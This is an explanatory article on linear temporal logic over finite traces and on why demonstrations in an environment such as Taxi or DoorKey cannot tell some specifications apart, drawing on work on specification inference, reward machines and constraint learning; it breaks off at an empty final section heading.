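# Temporal specifications that demonstrations in a given environment cannot tell apart

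## What are temporal specifications, environments and demonstrations?

A temporal specification is a precise rule about what must happen during a task, what must not happen, and in what order. For example, a rule for a mobile robot might be to visit the kitchen repeatedly, recharge from time to time and always stay within wifi range. This is close to the running example in the tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026). Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL). Computer scientists introduced LTL to specify concurrent programs, and people now also use it to monitor software, plan actions and control robots. Writing a correct formula takes training, so researchers have built programs that infer one from examples. Someone carries out the task in some environment, and the program searches for a formula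 that fits the recordings. More than one formula may fit, and how far the recordings narrow the choice depends on the environment, the demonstrator and the information available to the program.

### Propositions, traces and formulas

The building blocks are atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at any given moment and do not break down into simpler ones. A simulated taxi might have two propositions, p and g, where p is true while the passenger is in the taxi and g is true once the passenger has reached the destination. Each step is the set of propositions that are true at that moment, so a step here can be {}, {p}, {g} or {p, g}. A trace is a finite sequence of steps. In the trace {} {p} {g}, the taxi starts empty, then has the passenger on board, then has delivered the passenger.

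LTL on finite traces, or LTLf, is the variant of the logic for runs that end. The usual definition is the one by De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and with two basic temporal operators, X (next) and U (until). For a trace with steps numbered 0 to n:

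- X φ is true at step i if i < n and φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

F φ (eventually) abbreviates true U φ, and G φ (always) abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

| Formula | Condition on the trace | Satisfies it | Violates it |
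|---|---|---|---|
| F g | g is true at some step | {} {p} {g} | {} {p} {p} |
| G p | p is true at every step | {p} {p} {p} | {p} {p} {g} |
| X p | there is a second step, and p is true at it | {} {p} {g} | {} {} {p} |
| p U g | g is true at some step, and p at every step before it | {p} {p} {p} {g} | {p} {} {p} {g} |

On a finite trace, X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because there is no next step. X ¬g and ¬X g therefore differ. For example, the one-step trace {} satisfies ¬X g but not X ¬g. G F g means only that g is true at the last step of a finite trace, whereas on an infinite run it means that g keeps recurring forever, a pattern that Tumova and colleagues use for periodic surveillance.

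Useful rules usually nest the operators. Roy and Huang (2026) give a delivery robot the rule G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. The rule says that after every pickup there is a later delivery, with no other pickup in between. The trace {pickup} {deliver} satisfies it. Pickup is true at step 0, so "¬pickup U deliver" must be true at step 1, and it is because deliver is true there. The single-step trace {pickup, deliver} fails because the delivery must come at a later step and there is none. The trace {pickup} {pickup} {deliver} also fails because the robot picks something up again at step 1, before it has delivered.

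The language of a formula φ, written L(φ), is the set of all traces that satisfy φ. For every LTLf formula there is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly L(φ), which lets a computer reason about a language with infinitely many traces. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which the automaton has finitely many states, including an initial state and some accepting states, and a transition function that determines the next state from the current state and the set of propositions true at the current step. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after the last step.

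*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an underwater robot that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding coral reefs. The automaton for this mission starts in state q0. On the trace {} {shipwreck} {} {fish}, it stays in q0 at the first step, moves to q1 at the shipwreck, stays in q1 at the third step, and reaches q3, its only accepting state, at the fish. The state thus represents the part of the history that still matters.

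Translating a formula into an automaton can take time doubly exponential in the size of the formula, according to *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023). Not every automaton has an equivalent LTLf formula. For example, an automaton with two states can accept exactly the traces of even length, but De Giacomo and Vardi note that no LTLf formula expresses that property.

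### Environments and feasible traces

LTLf places no limits on what can follow what in a trace, but an environment does. In the simplest case, the environment E is a finite labelled transition system, which consists of a finite set of states, a start state, a finite set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and action, and a labelling function λ that gives the set of propositions true in each state. A sequence of n actions takes the system along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ from the start state, and the labels along this path form the trace λ(s₀) λ(s₁) … λ(sₙ). A trace is feasible if some sequence of actions can produce it, and L(E) is the set of all feasible traces.

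Roy and Huang use a version of Taxi, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, with 101 reachable states and six actions: four directions of travel, pick up and drop off. If the taxi drives straight to the passenger and then to the destination, the trace has some number of {} steps, then some number of {p} steps, then {g}. Any further action leaves the state unchanged, so {g} repeats. The trace {} {g} is a valid LTLf trace and satisfies F g, but it is not in L(E), because a delivery requires an earlier pickup. Some authors allow the empty trace and others exclude it, but it never arises in an environment because every feasible trace has at least one step, the label of the start state.

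In many environments, the same action can have different outcomes. A Markov decision process (MDP) therefore replaces the transition function with probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. An MDP with labelled states produces traces as before. A trace is feasible if it comes from a path on which every transition has positive probability, so the sizes of those positive probabilities don't affect L(E).

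*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses a small example of this kind. An agent patrols a four-by-four grid divided into rooms A, B, C and D, and sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. Each cell is labelled with its room, so a path through three cells of room A, one of B and one of C produces the trace A A A B C. The trace records which room the agent was in at each step, but not which cell.

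Papers define a step differently. Roy and Huang record a label at the start and after every action, even if nothing has changed. Tumova and colleagues work with infinite sequences and start a new step only when the set of true propositions changes. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, attach the labels to transitions instead of states. The choice matters most for the operator X, since "next" can mean the next action or the next change. From here on, a step is the label of a state, with one step for the start state and one after each action.

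### Policies, demonstrations and inference

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The basic form gives a probability π(a | s) for each action a in each state s, which is often not enough for temporal tasks. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid world where a robot has to reach a recharging tile without touching lava, and if it has stepped in water it must first visit a drying tile. A wet robot and a dry robot on the same tile should head in different directions, so the policy has to depend on the state and on either the history or some memory that summarises it.

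A demonstration is one run of a demonstrator's policy in the environment. The recording may contain the states and actions or only the resulting trace. An inference method searches a set of candidate formulas for one that fits such recordings. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues start with the dynamics M of the environment, a collection X of demonstrations, and a class Φ of candidate specifications, and seek the φ in Φ with the highest probability Pr(φ | M, X).

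Mere agreement with the demonstrations would be a poor measure of fit, since a formula that is true of every trace agrees with any set of successes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead compare the demonstrator with an agent that picks its actions at random. Suppose the demonstrator satisfies φ at rate s and the random agent at rate q. If s is below q, the candidate scores zero. Otherwise its score is approximately proportional to

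exp( |X| · [ s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q)) ] ),

where |X| is the number of demonstrations. If every demonstration satisfies φ, this simplifies to (1/q)^|X|. A formula that random behaviour satisfies one time in a hundred then gains a factor of 100 with each demonstration, one that it satisfies half the time gains a factor of 2, and one that is always true gains nothing.

The harder practical problem is the number of candidates. The class is often infinite, as *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) emphasises, and many candidates remain even under tight size limits. Roy and Huang's program generated up to 5.1 million formulas when searching for targets with only seven operators and literals over three propositions.

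### Reward functions and reward machines

The older way to describe a task to a learning agent is with a reward function, which assigns a number r(s, a, s′) to each transition. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning finds a policy from a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an optimal policy or, in practice, from demonstrations by someone who at least approximately maximises an unknown reward. Specification inference uses the same set-up. One can treat a formula as a reward that is 1 for a whole trace that satisfies it and 0 for any other.

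An ordinary reward function depends only on the current transition, so it cannot reward reaching the office *with coffee* unless the environment's state records whether the robot has coffee. A reward machine adds memory. It is a finite automaton that reads the true propositions at each step, changes state and outputs a reward. In the coffee example of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot reaches the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the run ends with a reward of 1. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the run ends with no reward. Although the reward depends on the history of the robot's locations, it depends only on the current transition between pairs of location and machine state, so standard learning methods apply to those pairs. Every ordinary reward function is a reward machine with a single state. Because its memory is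 finite, a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits to some place.

### What the learner observes

Some methods use only successful traces, or traces from a demonstrator who is trying to succeed. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues allow the teacher to fail occasionally, but the failures are not labeled. Such data contain few or no examples of what to avoid. Watanabe and colleagues learn the underwater mission from recordings of earlier missions. They supply the safety requirements separately, and their algorithm enforces these requirements throughout learning.

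Other methods work from traces labelled acceptable or unacceptable. A formula is consistent with the sample if it is true of every acceptable trace and false of every unacceptable one. The traces need not come from a competent demonstrator, so they can include mistakes that no expert would make. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, look for the smallest consistent formula. Their program checks whether any formula of size 1 fits, then size 2, and so on, using a Boolean satisfiability solver for each check. They insist on small formulas because large ones are trivial to find. A long enough chain of X operators can spell out the differences between the acceptable and unacceptable traces, but an engineer would learn little about the task from it.

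*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which recordings may be inaccurate because sensors fail or data go missing. It treats each recorded trace as one of several possible traces. For a fixed number k, it groups the recording with all traces of the same length that differ from it in at most k truth values. With propositions a and b and k = 1, the recording {a} {b} could stand for itself or for {} {b}, {a, b} {b}, {a} {a, b} or {a} {}. The program then searches for the smallest formula that correctly classifies at least one trace from each group, with a set tolerance for groups in which no trace fits. In tests with corrupted recordings, the formulas it found were closer to the true ones than those from earlier methods.

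The most informative data are the demonstrator's whole policy. Shehab and colleagues assume that the learner knows the probability of every action for each state and each sequence of labels that can lead there. In the patrol example, the learner knows what the agent does in room A at the start of a round, when it should head for B, and what it does in the same cell if it has already been to B and slipped back, when it should head for C. A few recorded runs might never include the slip. No finite set of demonstrations gives these probabilities exactly, but Shehab and colleagues need them only for histories up to a certain length, and enough runs of the optimal policy approximate them as closely as one likes. In a follow-up paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), the learner knows the policy but not which propositions are true in which states, and has to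 infer the labelling function together with the reward machine.

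## When does the environment make two different formulas indistinguishable?

Two formulas φ and ψ differ in meaning if some trace satisfies one and violates the other. The set of all such traces is their disagreement set, L(φ) △ L(ψ), where △ is the symmetric difference. Each member is a distinguishing trace, because a teacher who labels it acceptable or unacceptable rules out one of the formulas. But a teacher or demonstrator working in an environment E can only produce traces from L(E), the set of traces possible in E. If the disagreement set lies entirely outside L(E), nothing that happens in E can show which formula is right.

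### The definition

Roy and Huang call φ and ψ equivalent relative to E if

L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅,

which means that no feasible trace is in the disagreement set. A single formula can express the same condition. The formula φ ↔ ψ ("φ if and only if ψ") is true of a trace if φ and ψ are both true of it or both false, so it fails on exactly the traces in the disagreement set. φ and ψ are therefore equivalent relative to E exactly when every feasible trace satisfies φ ↔ ψ.

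A third version is L(φ) ∩ L(E) = L(ψ) ∩ L(E). The two formulas accept the same feasible traces but may differ on the others. Because this is an equality between sets, it defines an equivalence relation on formulas, with one class for each set of feasible traces that some formula can pick out.

Logically equivalent formulas have an empty disagreement set, so they are equivalent relative to every environment. Formulas that are not logically equivalent can still be equivalent relative to an environment if none of the traces in their disagreement set is feasible there. Roy and Huang count the empty trace as a trace, which gives a small example. G F a is true of the empty trace and F G a is false of it, but on every other finite trace both formulas mean that a is true at the last step. No environment produces the empty trace, so the two formulas are equivalent relative to every environment.

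The relation does not depend on how likely a trace is. A single feasible trace that distinguishes two formulas puts them in different classes, even if it would occur only once in a million runs.

### The taxi example

In the taxi world, let p mean that the passenger is in the taxi and g that the passenger has been delivered. The formula F g means "eventually deliver", and F(p ∧ F g) means "eventually pick up, then deliver". Every trace that satisfies the longer formula also satisfies the shorter one, so they disagree only on traces where g is true at some step and p is false at every step up to and including the last one where g is true. Two such traces are {} {g} and {g} {p}, the second of which has the pickup after the delivery.

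The taxi world contains no trace like that. According to the Taxi documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the program Roy and Huang used, the passenger starts neither in the taxi nor at the destination. Roy and Huang fix the destination. In every reachable state except the one after delivery, the taxi is on one of 25 squares and the passenger is either in the taxi or at one of the three other stops. The only way to reach the state after delivery is to drop the passenger off at the destination, which requires the passenger to be in the taxi. The original game deducts 10 points for trying to drop off a passenger who isn't there, but the attempt does not make g true. Every feasible trace that contains g therefore has p at an earlier step, so F g and F(p ∧ F g) are equivalent relative to this environment.

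| Trace | F g | F(p ∧ F g) | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} {} {} | violated | violated | Yes, the taxi can drive around empty |
| {} … {} {p} … {p} {g} | satisfied | satisfied | Yes, with enough steps for each drive |
| {} {p, g} | satisfied | satisfied | No, the passenger cannot be in the taxi and already delivered |
| {} {g} | satisfied | violated | No, nobody has picked the passenger up |

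Only the last trace could separate the formulas, and it is infeasible. The trace {} {p, g} is also infeasible, but that makes no difference because both formulas accept it.

Roy and Huang's third taxi formula, G(p → F g), requires a delivery only if there is a pickup. It is not in the same class as F g, because the one-step trace {}, the label of the start state, satisfies G(p → F g) and violates F g. A teacher can therefore distinguish the two formulas by labeling that trace.

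### What makes distinguishing traces infeasible

The taxi case arises because a delivery physically requires a pickup. MiniGrid's DoorKey, another of Roy and Huang's test environments, has a chain of such preconditions. According to the Farama Foundation's description, the agent must pick up a key to unlock a door and then get to a goal square. Roy and Huang use k for carrying the key, o for an open door and g for reaching the goal. Any run that reaches the goal has had the key and opened the door, so F g, F(o ∧ F g) and F(k ∧ F g) are all equivalent relative to DoorKey. Roy and Huang's targets include F g and F(o ∧ F g) for the smaller of two layouts, and F g and F(k ∧ F g) for the larger one, so in each layout every run satisfies both of these targets or neither.

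A precondition also forces an order on events, so a clause that forbids the wrong order has no effect. Another DoorKey target is ¬o U k, which requires the agent to get the key at some point and the door not to be open before that. The door starts locked and only the key unlocks it, so the requirement on the door always holds, and the formula is equivalent to F k in DoorKey. In the Office world, by contrast, an agent moves through a grid of rooms and can visit the office (g) before it fetches coffee (f). A run that does this and ends at the coffee satisfies F f ∧ F g but violates F(f ∧ F g), so these two formulas are distinguishable.

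Two different formulas can become equivalent when the environment makes an event irreversible. In the taxi world, g stays true after a delivery, so F g is equivalent to G F g, which requires g at the last step. The trace {g} {} satisfies only the first formula, but it is infeasible. In DoorKey, the agent cannot drop the key. The formula G(k → F o) requires that whenever the agent has the key, the door is open then or later. An agent that has picked up the key still has it at the last step, and no step follows, so the door must be open at that step. Relative to DoorKey, the formula therefore means that the agent never picks up the key or the run ends with the door open. On arbitrary traces it is weaker, since {k} {o} {} satisfies it although the door is shut at the end. Both equivalences depend on modelling choices. Roy and Huang made the final states permanent and left out the drop action,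 and a different model of the same task could make the formulas distinguishable.

Demonstrations also cannot distinguish "now or later" from "strictly later" when the two events cannot happen at the same step. Roy and Huang's delivery robot, for instance, must deliver strictly later than it picks up. If it picked things up in one room and delivered them in another, no run would contain a step with both propositions, and G(pickup → F deliver) would be equivalent to G(pickup → X F deliver). A teacher would never get the chance to reject {pickup, deliver}, which would separate the two formulas. In the taxi world, F(p ∧ F g) and F(p ∧ X F g) are equivalent for the same reason.

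Formulas are evaluated from the first step, so a fixed start state can decide a formula before the agent acts. In the Office world, the agent always starts in the same unlabelled cell. Roy and Huang point out that a formula requiring it to start in a labelled cell is therefore equivalent to false on feasible traces. For example, f ∧ ψ fails on every feasible trace, whatever ψ is. So does f U g, because it needs f or g to be true at step 0. In contrast, a → X(b U c), where a, b and c are labelled locations, is true on every feasible trace because a is false at the start. On arbitrary traces the same formula is a substantial requirement, and Roy and Huang use it as a target in that setting.

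The formulas that are true of every feasible trace form one class of indistinguishable formulas, and those true of none form another. The first class is more troublesome in practice because, if τ belongs to it, φ ∧ τ is indistinguishable from φ in E for any formula φ. In DoorKey, G(o → k) belongs to this class because the door is never open unless the agent is carrying the key. A teacher who considers this rule essential would label every run the same way as a teacher who doesn't care about it. More generally, φ and ψ are indistinguishable in E exactly when φ ↔ ψ is true of every feasible trace.

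### How far labelled traces can narrow the choice

Roy and Huang's method shows that a learner can identify a target formula up to equivalence relative to E. A teacher knows the target and labels the traces that the learner presents. The learner has a finite set H of candidates, such as all formulas up to a certain size, and keeps those that fit the labels so far. It takes one of these as its hypothesis, picks a rival candidate and looks for a feasible trace on which the two disagree. If it finds one, the teacher labels the trace, and the learner discards every candidate that gives the wrong verdict. If there is no such trace, the learner discards the rival without asking the teacher. The discarded rival may be the target itself, but only when the hypothesis is already equivalent to the target relative to E.

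Their Theorem 2 assumes that H contains the target and that the search finds a feasible distinguishing trace whenever one exists. Let N be the number of equivalence classes in H relative to E. After any initial sample of labelled traces, the learner asks at most N − 1 queries and ends with a hypothesis equivalent to the target relative to E.

The proof relies on the fact that formulas in the same class agree on every feasible trace, so a label is consistent with all of them or with none. The labels come from the target, so they never rule out its class. Each query uses a trace on which the hypothesis and a rival disagree, so either label rules out the class of one of them. With N classes, the learner therefore makes at most N − 1 queries. It stops when no remaining candidate disagrees with the hypothesis on any feasible trace. The target's class still has a candidate at that point, so the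 hypothesis must belong to that class.

Suppose H contains only the three taxi formulas F g, F(p ∧ F g) and G(p → F g). They form two classes, so one query is enough. If the teacher rejects the trace {}, the learner discards G(p → F g) and keeps the other two. With arbitrary traces there would be three classes, and the learner could also ask about {} {g} to decide between the remaining two formulas. An environment can thus save queries, but the learner may end up with several formulas instead of one.

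No learning method can distinguish two formulas in the same class from labels alone, because the teacher would have given identical labels under either formula. Unlabelled demonstrations do no better under the score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, which compares the demonstrator's success rate with a random agent's. In the taxi world, each rate is the same for F g as for F(p ∧ F g), so the scores are identical for any number of demonstrations. Even the complete policy of a demonstrator who maximises the chance of success would not help, because any policy is as likely to satisfy one formula as the other. A learner can still choose between them on other grounds, such as a preference for short formulas, but that preference selects F g whether or not the teacher had the pickup in mind.

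### Attainable label sequences in earlier work

Research on reward machines encountered the same limit some years earlier. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that receives rewards without knowing the machine that generates them. The agent acts on a hypothesis about the machine. When the rewards in an episode contradict the hypothesis, the agent stores the episode and replaces the hypothesis with the smallest machine that fits every stored episode. The paper's "attainable label sequences" are feasible traces, except that the labels belong to transitions instead of states.

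Xu and colleagues observe in a footnote that several reward machines can encode the reward function of one MDP. These machines agree on every label sequence attainable in the MDP but may differ on the rest. The paper assumes a unique machine to simplify the exposition, although the algorithm does not need one. It proves that, if episodes are long enough, the agent will with probability 1 arrive at a machine that agrees with the true one on every attainable sequence. Each stored episode permanently rules out the agent's current machine, and only finitely many machines are no larger than the true one, so the agent eventually stops changing machines. It cannot stop at a machine that is wrong about an attainable sequence, because its random exploration would at some point produce a sequence that exposes the error.

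In one of their experiments, a simulated car had to drive to a destination in a residential area, stopping for exactly one time unit at intersections when it was on an ordinary road and not stopping when it was on a priority road. In a typical run, the final machine differed from the true one but was equivalent to it on all attainable label sequences. This fully met the paper's goal, because the agent only needed an optimal policy for the same MDP, and the two machines give the same reward for anything the car can do there.

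The result also applies to formulas. For each of φ and ψ, we can build a reward machine that outputs 1 at each step where the trace so far satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Every prefix of a feasible trace is also feasible, so the two machines give the same rewards on all feasible traces exactly when φ and ψ are equivalent relative to E.

Later papers on reward machines use the same idea. *Reward-Machine-Guided, Self-Paced Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats the observation that machines for the same reward function may differ on label sequences that match no trajectory. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine* (2024), Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues use a language model to propose automata that indicate which label sequences might earn a reward. Their main proof shows that the agent learns a machine equivalent to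 the true one on all label sequences, assuming every sequence is attainable. An appendix drops this assumption, so the agent can no longer identify the true machine uniquely, and any machine that agrees with the true one on the attainable sequences is a valid solution.

The appendix also relaxes the test for the language model's suggestions. Normally, an automaton is compatible with the true machine if it accepts every label sequence that ends in a positive reward. When some sequences are unattainable, it only has to accept the attainable sequences that end in a positive reward, so a suggestion can be wrong about unattainable ones and still pass. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues say that these complications make learning harder, whereas Roy and Huang find that an environment can reduce the number of queries. Both can be true because there are fewer classes to separate, but the algorithm has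 to keep track of what the environment allows and may need longer episodes to find a sequence that separates them.

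## Which further formulas stay indistinguishable because of how the demonstrator behaves?

Two formulas can disagree on a feasible trace and still look the same to a learner who only watches a demonstrator, because a demonstrator usually produces only a small part of L(E). Let R, the demonstrator's reachable behaviour, be the set of feasible traces the demonstrator produces with positive probability. In the taxi world, L(E) contains runs in which the taxi drives around empty until the recording stops, but a driver who always delivers the passenger never produces such a run.

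If a teacher labels each of these runs as acceptable or unacceptable, enough runs will distinguish two formulas exactly when some trace in R satisfies one and violates the other. This is environment-relative equivalence with R in place of L(E), and it still divides formulas into equivalence classes. But most demonstrations are unlabeled, so the learner has to assume something about how the demonstrator chose actions, and which formulas it can rule out depends on that assumption.

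### Successful runs

Suppose the learner assumes only that every recorded run is a success. Then the only evidence against ψ is a run that violates it. Demonstrations therefore never refute ψ if and only if R ⊆ L(ψ), that is, if ψ accepts every trace the demonstrator produces.

If the task is to reach g and avoid the hazard n, or F g ∧ G ¬n, every successful run also satisfies F g, so no number of such demonstrations will refute F g. One of Roy and Huang's Office targets, F f ∧ G ¬n, has the same form. If the task is only F g and the demonstrator sometimes crosses n on the way, the first run that does so refutes F g ∧ G ¬n. A learner may therefore discover from demonstrations that its initial rule is too strict, but never that it is too lax.

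The surviving formulas do not form an equivalence class, because the relation is not symmetric. They include the demonstrator's actual formula, every formula it implies, and any stricter formula that the demonstrator happens to satisfy every time. They can disagree on feasible traces. For example, the formula "true", which accepts every trace, always survives alongside F g, but an empty taxi that never picks anyone up satisfies "true" and violates F g.

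The learner needs a further preference to choose among the remaining formulas. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) look for formulas that are concise and have a minimal language. Conciseness alone would favour "true", while a small language alone would favour a long formula that accepts only the recorded traces. In the hazard example, a preference for small languages selects F g ∧ G ¬n over F g whenever no recorded run touches n, even if the demonstrator never cared about n.

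Research on learning constraints often favors the opposite conclusion. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints may explain the same demonstrations, so methods look for the minimal set that makes the demonstrations most likely. If the demonstrations are equally likely with and without the hazard rule, this preference drops the rule. The same data thus lead to opposite conclusions about n and do not determine which is right.

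### Optimal demonstrators

A learner can rule out more by assuming that the demonstrator does the task as cheaply as possible. Consider a grid of nine squares:

| Start | Corridor | Goal (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Side square | Hazard (n) | Empty |
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

The agent moves one square up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is, and once it reaches the goal it stays there. The demonstrator uses as few moves as the task allows.

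The corridor route takes two moves, avoids the hazard, and is shorter than every other route. Demonstrators that take the shortest route therefore produce {} {} {g} whether their task is F g or F g ∧ G ¬n. The formulas disagree on the feasible trace {} {} {n} {} {g}, so a teacher could distinguish them by labelling it. But neither demonstrator will produce that trace unless the shortest route changes, for example because the corridor is blocked.

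The assumption of optimality does refute other formulas. If the task were "true", an optimal demonstrator would have stayed at the start, since that satisfies "true" at no cost. The two moves are therefore evidence against "true", although they satisfy it. In general, an optimal demonstrator with task ψ would not choose a path if a lower-cost path satisfied ψ. In the grid, this gives no evidence about n because no path with a lower cost than the corridor reaches the goal. If the demonstrator had taken a long detour around n, that would have been evidence about n.

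*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm proposes a formula that all the demonstrations satisfy, then searches for a path that also satisfies it but has a lower objective value than a demonstration, where the objective is what the demonstrator minimizes. Any such path must violate the true formula, so the algorithm adds it as a negative example and proposes another formula. If a demonstration's objective value may be up to 1 + δ times the optimum, only paths with a value below the demonstration's value divided by 1 + δ count as negative examples.

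The paper compares several assumptions about the demonstrator. If the learner assumes only that the demonstrator's choices satisfy the formula, even trivially true formulas remain candidates. If the learner assumes the demonstrator is globally optimal, a formula remains a candidate only if the demonstrated path is a minimum-cost path that satisfies it. An intermediate assumption is roughly that the demonstrator never visits or avoids a region at extra cost unless the task requires it. Theorem 3 in the paper proves that the candidates left by a stronger assumption are a subset of those left by a weaker one.

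Some formulas remain indistinguishable even if the demonstrator is globally optimal. In one example, the task is to visit region 1 and then region 2, and a demonstrated path passes through both in that order. The path rules out "visit region 1 or region 2", because an optimal path for that task would visit only one, but it doesn't rule out "visit both, in any order", for which it is also optimal.

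The same thing happens in their experiment with a robot that has to go to a mug, then to a coffee machine, then to a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From a demonstration on one floor plan, the algorithm learned everything except the rule that the robot must visit the coffee machine before the goal. The best paths with and without that rule had the same cost. On another floor plan, the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, although going to the goal first would have had a lower cost. With both demonstrations, the algorithm recovered the full formula.

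Demonstrations can also include a required event without giving any evidence that it is required. Chou and colleagues had people demonstrate a drink-making task with a simulated robot arm, and both demonstrations passed through a region irrelevant to the task. The learned formula correctly left the region out. Chou and colleagues explain that visiting it did not increase the cost of the path, so the visit was not guaranteed to appear in the formula. The same paths would have been just as good if the task had required the visit.

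### How much of a constraint can safe demonstrations reveal?

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) address this question in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* for rules of the form "never enter the unsafe set". They assume the learner knows the start, the goal, the dynamics and the cost that the demonstrator minimises. Any path that satisfies the known start, goal and dynamics but has a lower cost than an optimal demonstration must therefore enter the unsafe set somewhere.

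The example is a five-by-five grid where the agent can also move diagonally and has to avoid a U-shaped set of cells. Before any demonstration, any of the 2²⁵ sets of cells, about 34 million, could be the unsafe one. The table lists how many remain possible after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Using the safe paths only | Also using cheaper paths not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
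| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ over two cells, at least one of which must be unsafe. No further task on this grid would distinguish them, because every more efficient path through one of these cells also passes through the other.

More generally, their Theorem 1 shows that if the agent can move at most a distance Δx in one step, the learner can prove that a state is unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the boundary of the unsafe set. A path to a state deeper inside has to pass through other unsafe states first, and any of those could be the reason the demonstrator rejected the path. In continuous time, the learner can prove only that states on the boundary are unsafe. The cost function can further limit what the learner can prove. If the demonstrator minimises path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration reveals no unsafe states, because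 no shorter path exists between its ends.

Imperfect demonstrators give weaker evidence about which paths are unsafe. Chou and colleagues recorded people steering around an obstacle in a driving simulator. They treated a path as certainly unsafe if its cost was below 90% of the demonstration's cost. Between 90% and 100%, the probability they assigned to a path being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0, since the driver might have missed a slightly better safe route.

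A safe expert may also avoid more than the rule forbids. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that learning a constraint from safe experts recovers a backward reachable tube instead of the true failure set. The tube is roughly the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a competent driver avoids hitting a wall and also avoids approaching it too fast to stop. The demonstrations therefore do not show whether the rule is "never crash" or "never get into a state where a crash is inevitable".

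A learner could try to fill such gaps by exploring, but *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) points out that exploration is often costly or unsafe when the constraint is unknown. It relies instead on the mathematical conditions for an optimal path. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses the different problem of choosing among the constraints that remain. It ranks them by how likely they make the demonstrations, which requires a model that assigns probabilities to a demonstrator's actions.

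### Noisy demonstrators

A common model assumes that the demonstrator succeeds more often than chance but is otherwise as random as possible. In a deterministic environment, fix the number of moves in a run and consider the feasible traces of that length. The probability of a trace τ is then

Pr(τ | φ) = exp(β · v(τ)) / Z,

where v(τ) is 1 if τ satisfies φ and 0 if it does not, β is a positive number that measures how strongly the demonstrator favours success, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

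Suppose that φ and ψ give the same distribution. Under φ, a trace has probability exp(β)/Z if it satisfies φ and 1/Z otherwise, which leaves two cases:

- If φ is true of some feasible traces and false of others, the more probable traces are exactly the ones that satisfy φ. By the same reasoning they are exactly the ones that satisfy ψ, so the two formulas agree on every feasible trace of this length.
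- If φ is true of all feasible traces or of none, every trace is equally probable. ψ must then also be true of all or of none, because otherwise some traces would be more probable than others.

Therefore, either the formulas agree on all feasible traces of this length, or one is true of all of them and the other is true of none. The converse also holds, because the distributions are identical in both cases.

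Under the "all or none" exception, the demonstrator behaves randomly both when a task is impossible and when it cannot fail. In the nine-square grid, the goal is two moves from the start, so every one-move trace violates F g and satisfies "true". The demonstrator therefore acts the same way under both formulas, although they disagree on every run. With two moves, the demonstrator favours the trace {} {} {g} under F g but favours no trace under "true".

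The length of the runs also determines whether demonstrations can reveal the hazard rule. No run of three moves or fewer contains both n and g, so F g and F g ∧ G ¬n agree on all of them. They disagree on some runs of four moves. Of the 256 possible four-move sequences, 41 reach the goal, and 4 of those cross the hazard first. We can apply the model to move sequences instead of traces without changing the argument above, because the number of sequences that produce a trace does not depend on the formula. With β = 5, the demonstrator crosses the hazard and then reaches the goal in about 9% of runs if the task is F g, but in 0.07% if the task includes avoiding n. A few dozen runs would probably be enough to show the difference.

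Whether the demonstrations provide any information about the hazard depends mainly on whether the demonstrator cares about route length, not on mistakes. As β grows, the demonstrator stops failing, but under F g it still crosses the hazard in 4 of every 41 runs, because the model makes all successful runs equally attractive. A demonstrator that always takes the shortest route never crosses the hazard.

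### Adding the dynamics

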